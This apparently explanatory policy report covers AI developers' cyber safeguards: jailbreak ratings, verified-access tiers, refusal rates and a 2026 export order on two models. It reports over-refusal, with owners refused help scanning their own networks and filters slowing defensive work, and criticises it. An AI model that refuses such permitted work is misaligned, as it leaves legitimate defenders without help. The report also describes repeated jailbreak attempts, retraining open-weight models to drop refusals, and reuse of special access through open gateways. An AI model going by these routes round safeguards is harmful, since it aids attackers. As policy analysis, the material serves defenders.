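These categories draw the line between finding a server and attacking it in much the same place as the release standard would. A beginner could often get help with a simple Ollama scanner, but should have more trouble getting a set of attacks on MCP servers. But because of the safety margin, some owners who ask for help scanning their own network will get a refusal.

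Anthropic has also proposed a scale for rating "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards. One thing it measures is how much a jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already has, which is close to the idea of marginal effect. In one example, a jailbreak is rated zero because the model finds a well-known flaw that every scanner already detects. By the same reasoning, getting a model to write a basic Ollama scanner would score zero, because several are free to download.

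In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that OpenAI was similarly focusing less on what its models may do and more on who may use their most sensitive abilities. Individual applicants must have their government ID checked, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that since September they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed key.

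Verification alone does little to help defenders run attack tests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of advanced cyber requests, such as building exploits or bypassing logins. The version for OpenAI's first tier of verified defenders answered 2%, and a specialised model for the second tier answered 95%. These figures don't cover routine scanning, but they suggest that a company testing its own MCP server might need the second tier.

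Anthropic offers that kind of access through its *Cyber Verification Program*. Individuals can apply for the defensive tier, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Penetration testing and exploit development require a higher tier, which is open only to organisations, so a researcher who works alone can't qualify for it, however good their record. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates.

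Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program also affects people who build scanners. Approval normally covers security work on an organisation's own systems, independent bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure. An earlier edition of *Cyber Verification Program* listed a scanner as an example of a customer product and said Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for such products. Anthropic now accepts them for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Under these terms, a company could build a scanner that finds open servers and explains the risk, but not one that lets customers direct the model's attacks.

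Exposed gateways could undermine identity checks. If a verified company keeps its Anthropic key in an open LiteLLM gateway, a stranger can use the company's special access without showing ID. Anthropic limits the usefulness of stolen keys by requiring keys in the defensive tier to expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it doesn't allow keys in that tier at all. But a gateway that can obtain fresh credentials may still forward a stranger's requests, so the company also has to put a login on the gateway.

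The evidence on how well the filters work comes mainly from the developers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's newer model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting through within eight tries. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other filters and monitors accounts for misuse, so the true odds should be lower. OpenAI also expects these safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate defensive work.

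### A government order against two models

In June 2026 the US government briefly applied export controls to the models themselves. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the government exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction, and Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the government withdrew the order on 30 June.

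The order shows that a government can cut attackers off from a hosted model within days, but defenders lost access too. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, which conflicts with BIS's answer about penetration testers. Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning could apply to online security tools that find vulnerabilities. If it did, a hosted scanner might need licences that a downloadable one would not, and companies would have a reason to publish their tools instead of keeping control of them.

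### The gap left by open-weight models

None of these controls works on an open-weight model. Anyone can download and run it, so its developer can't check users' identities, watch for misuse or withdraw the model later. People can also retrain it to stop refusing requests, which is how they make uncensored models like those that visitors tried to install on the Danish decoys. An attacker doesn't need a powerful computer, because an open Ollama server may run such a model for free.

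OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced the company's verification scheme, argues for giving defenders early access because many models with strong cyber abilities, including open-weight ones, will soon be widely available. That argument is sound for difficult work, such as finding unknown flaws in Ollama's code, as long as hosted models are better at it than open-weight ones. Defenders can then find and fix some flaws before attackers have equally good tools.

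The lead that the best hosted models have over open-weight models matters much less for scanning, because even an open-weight model that is well behind can write a basic scanner. Refusing to write one therefore inconveniences server owners without stopping many attackers. AI developers could reasonably allow such requests from everyone and keep identity checks for attacks that open-weight models can't yet produce reliably.
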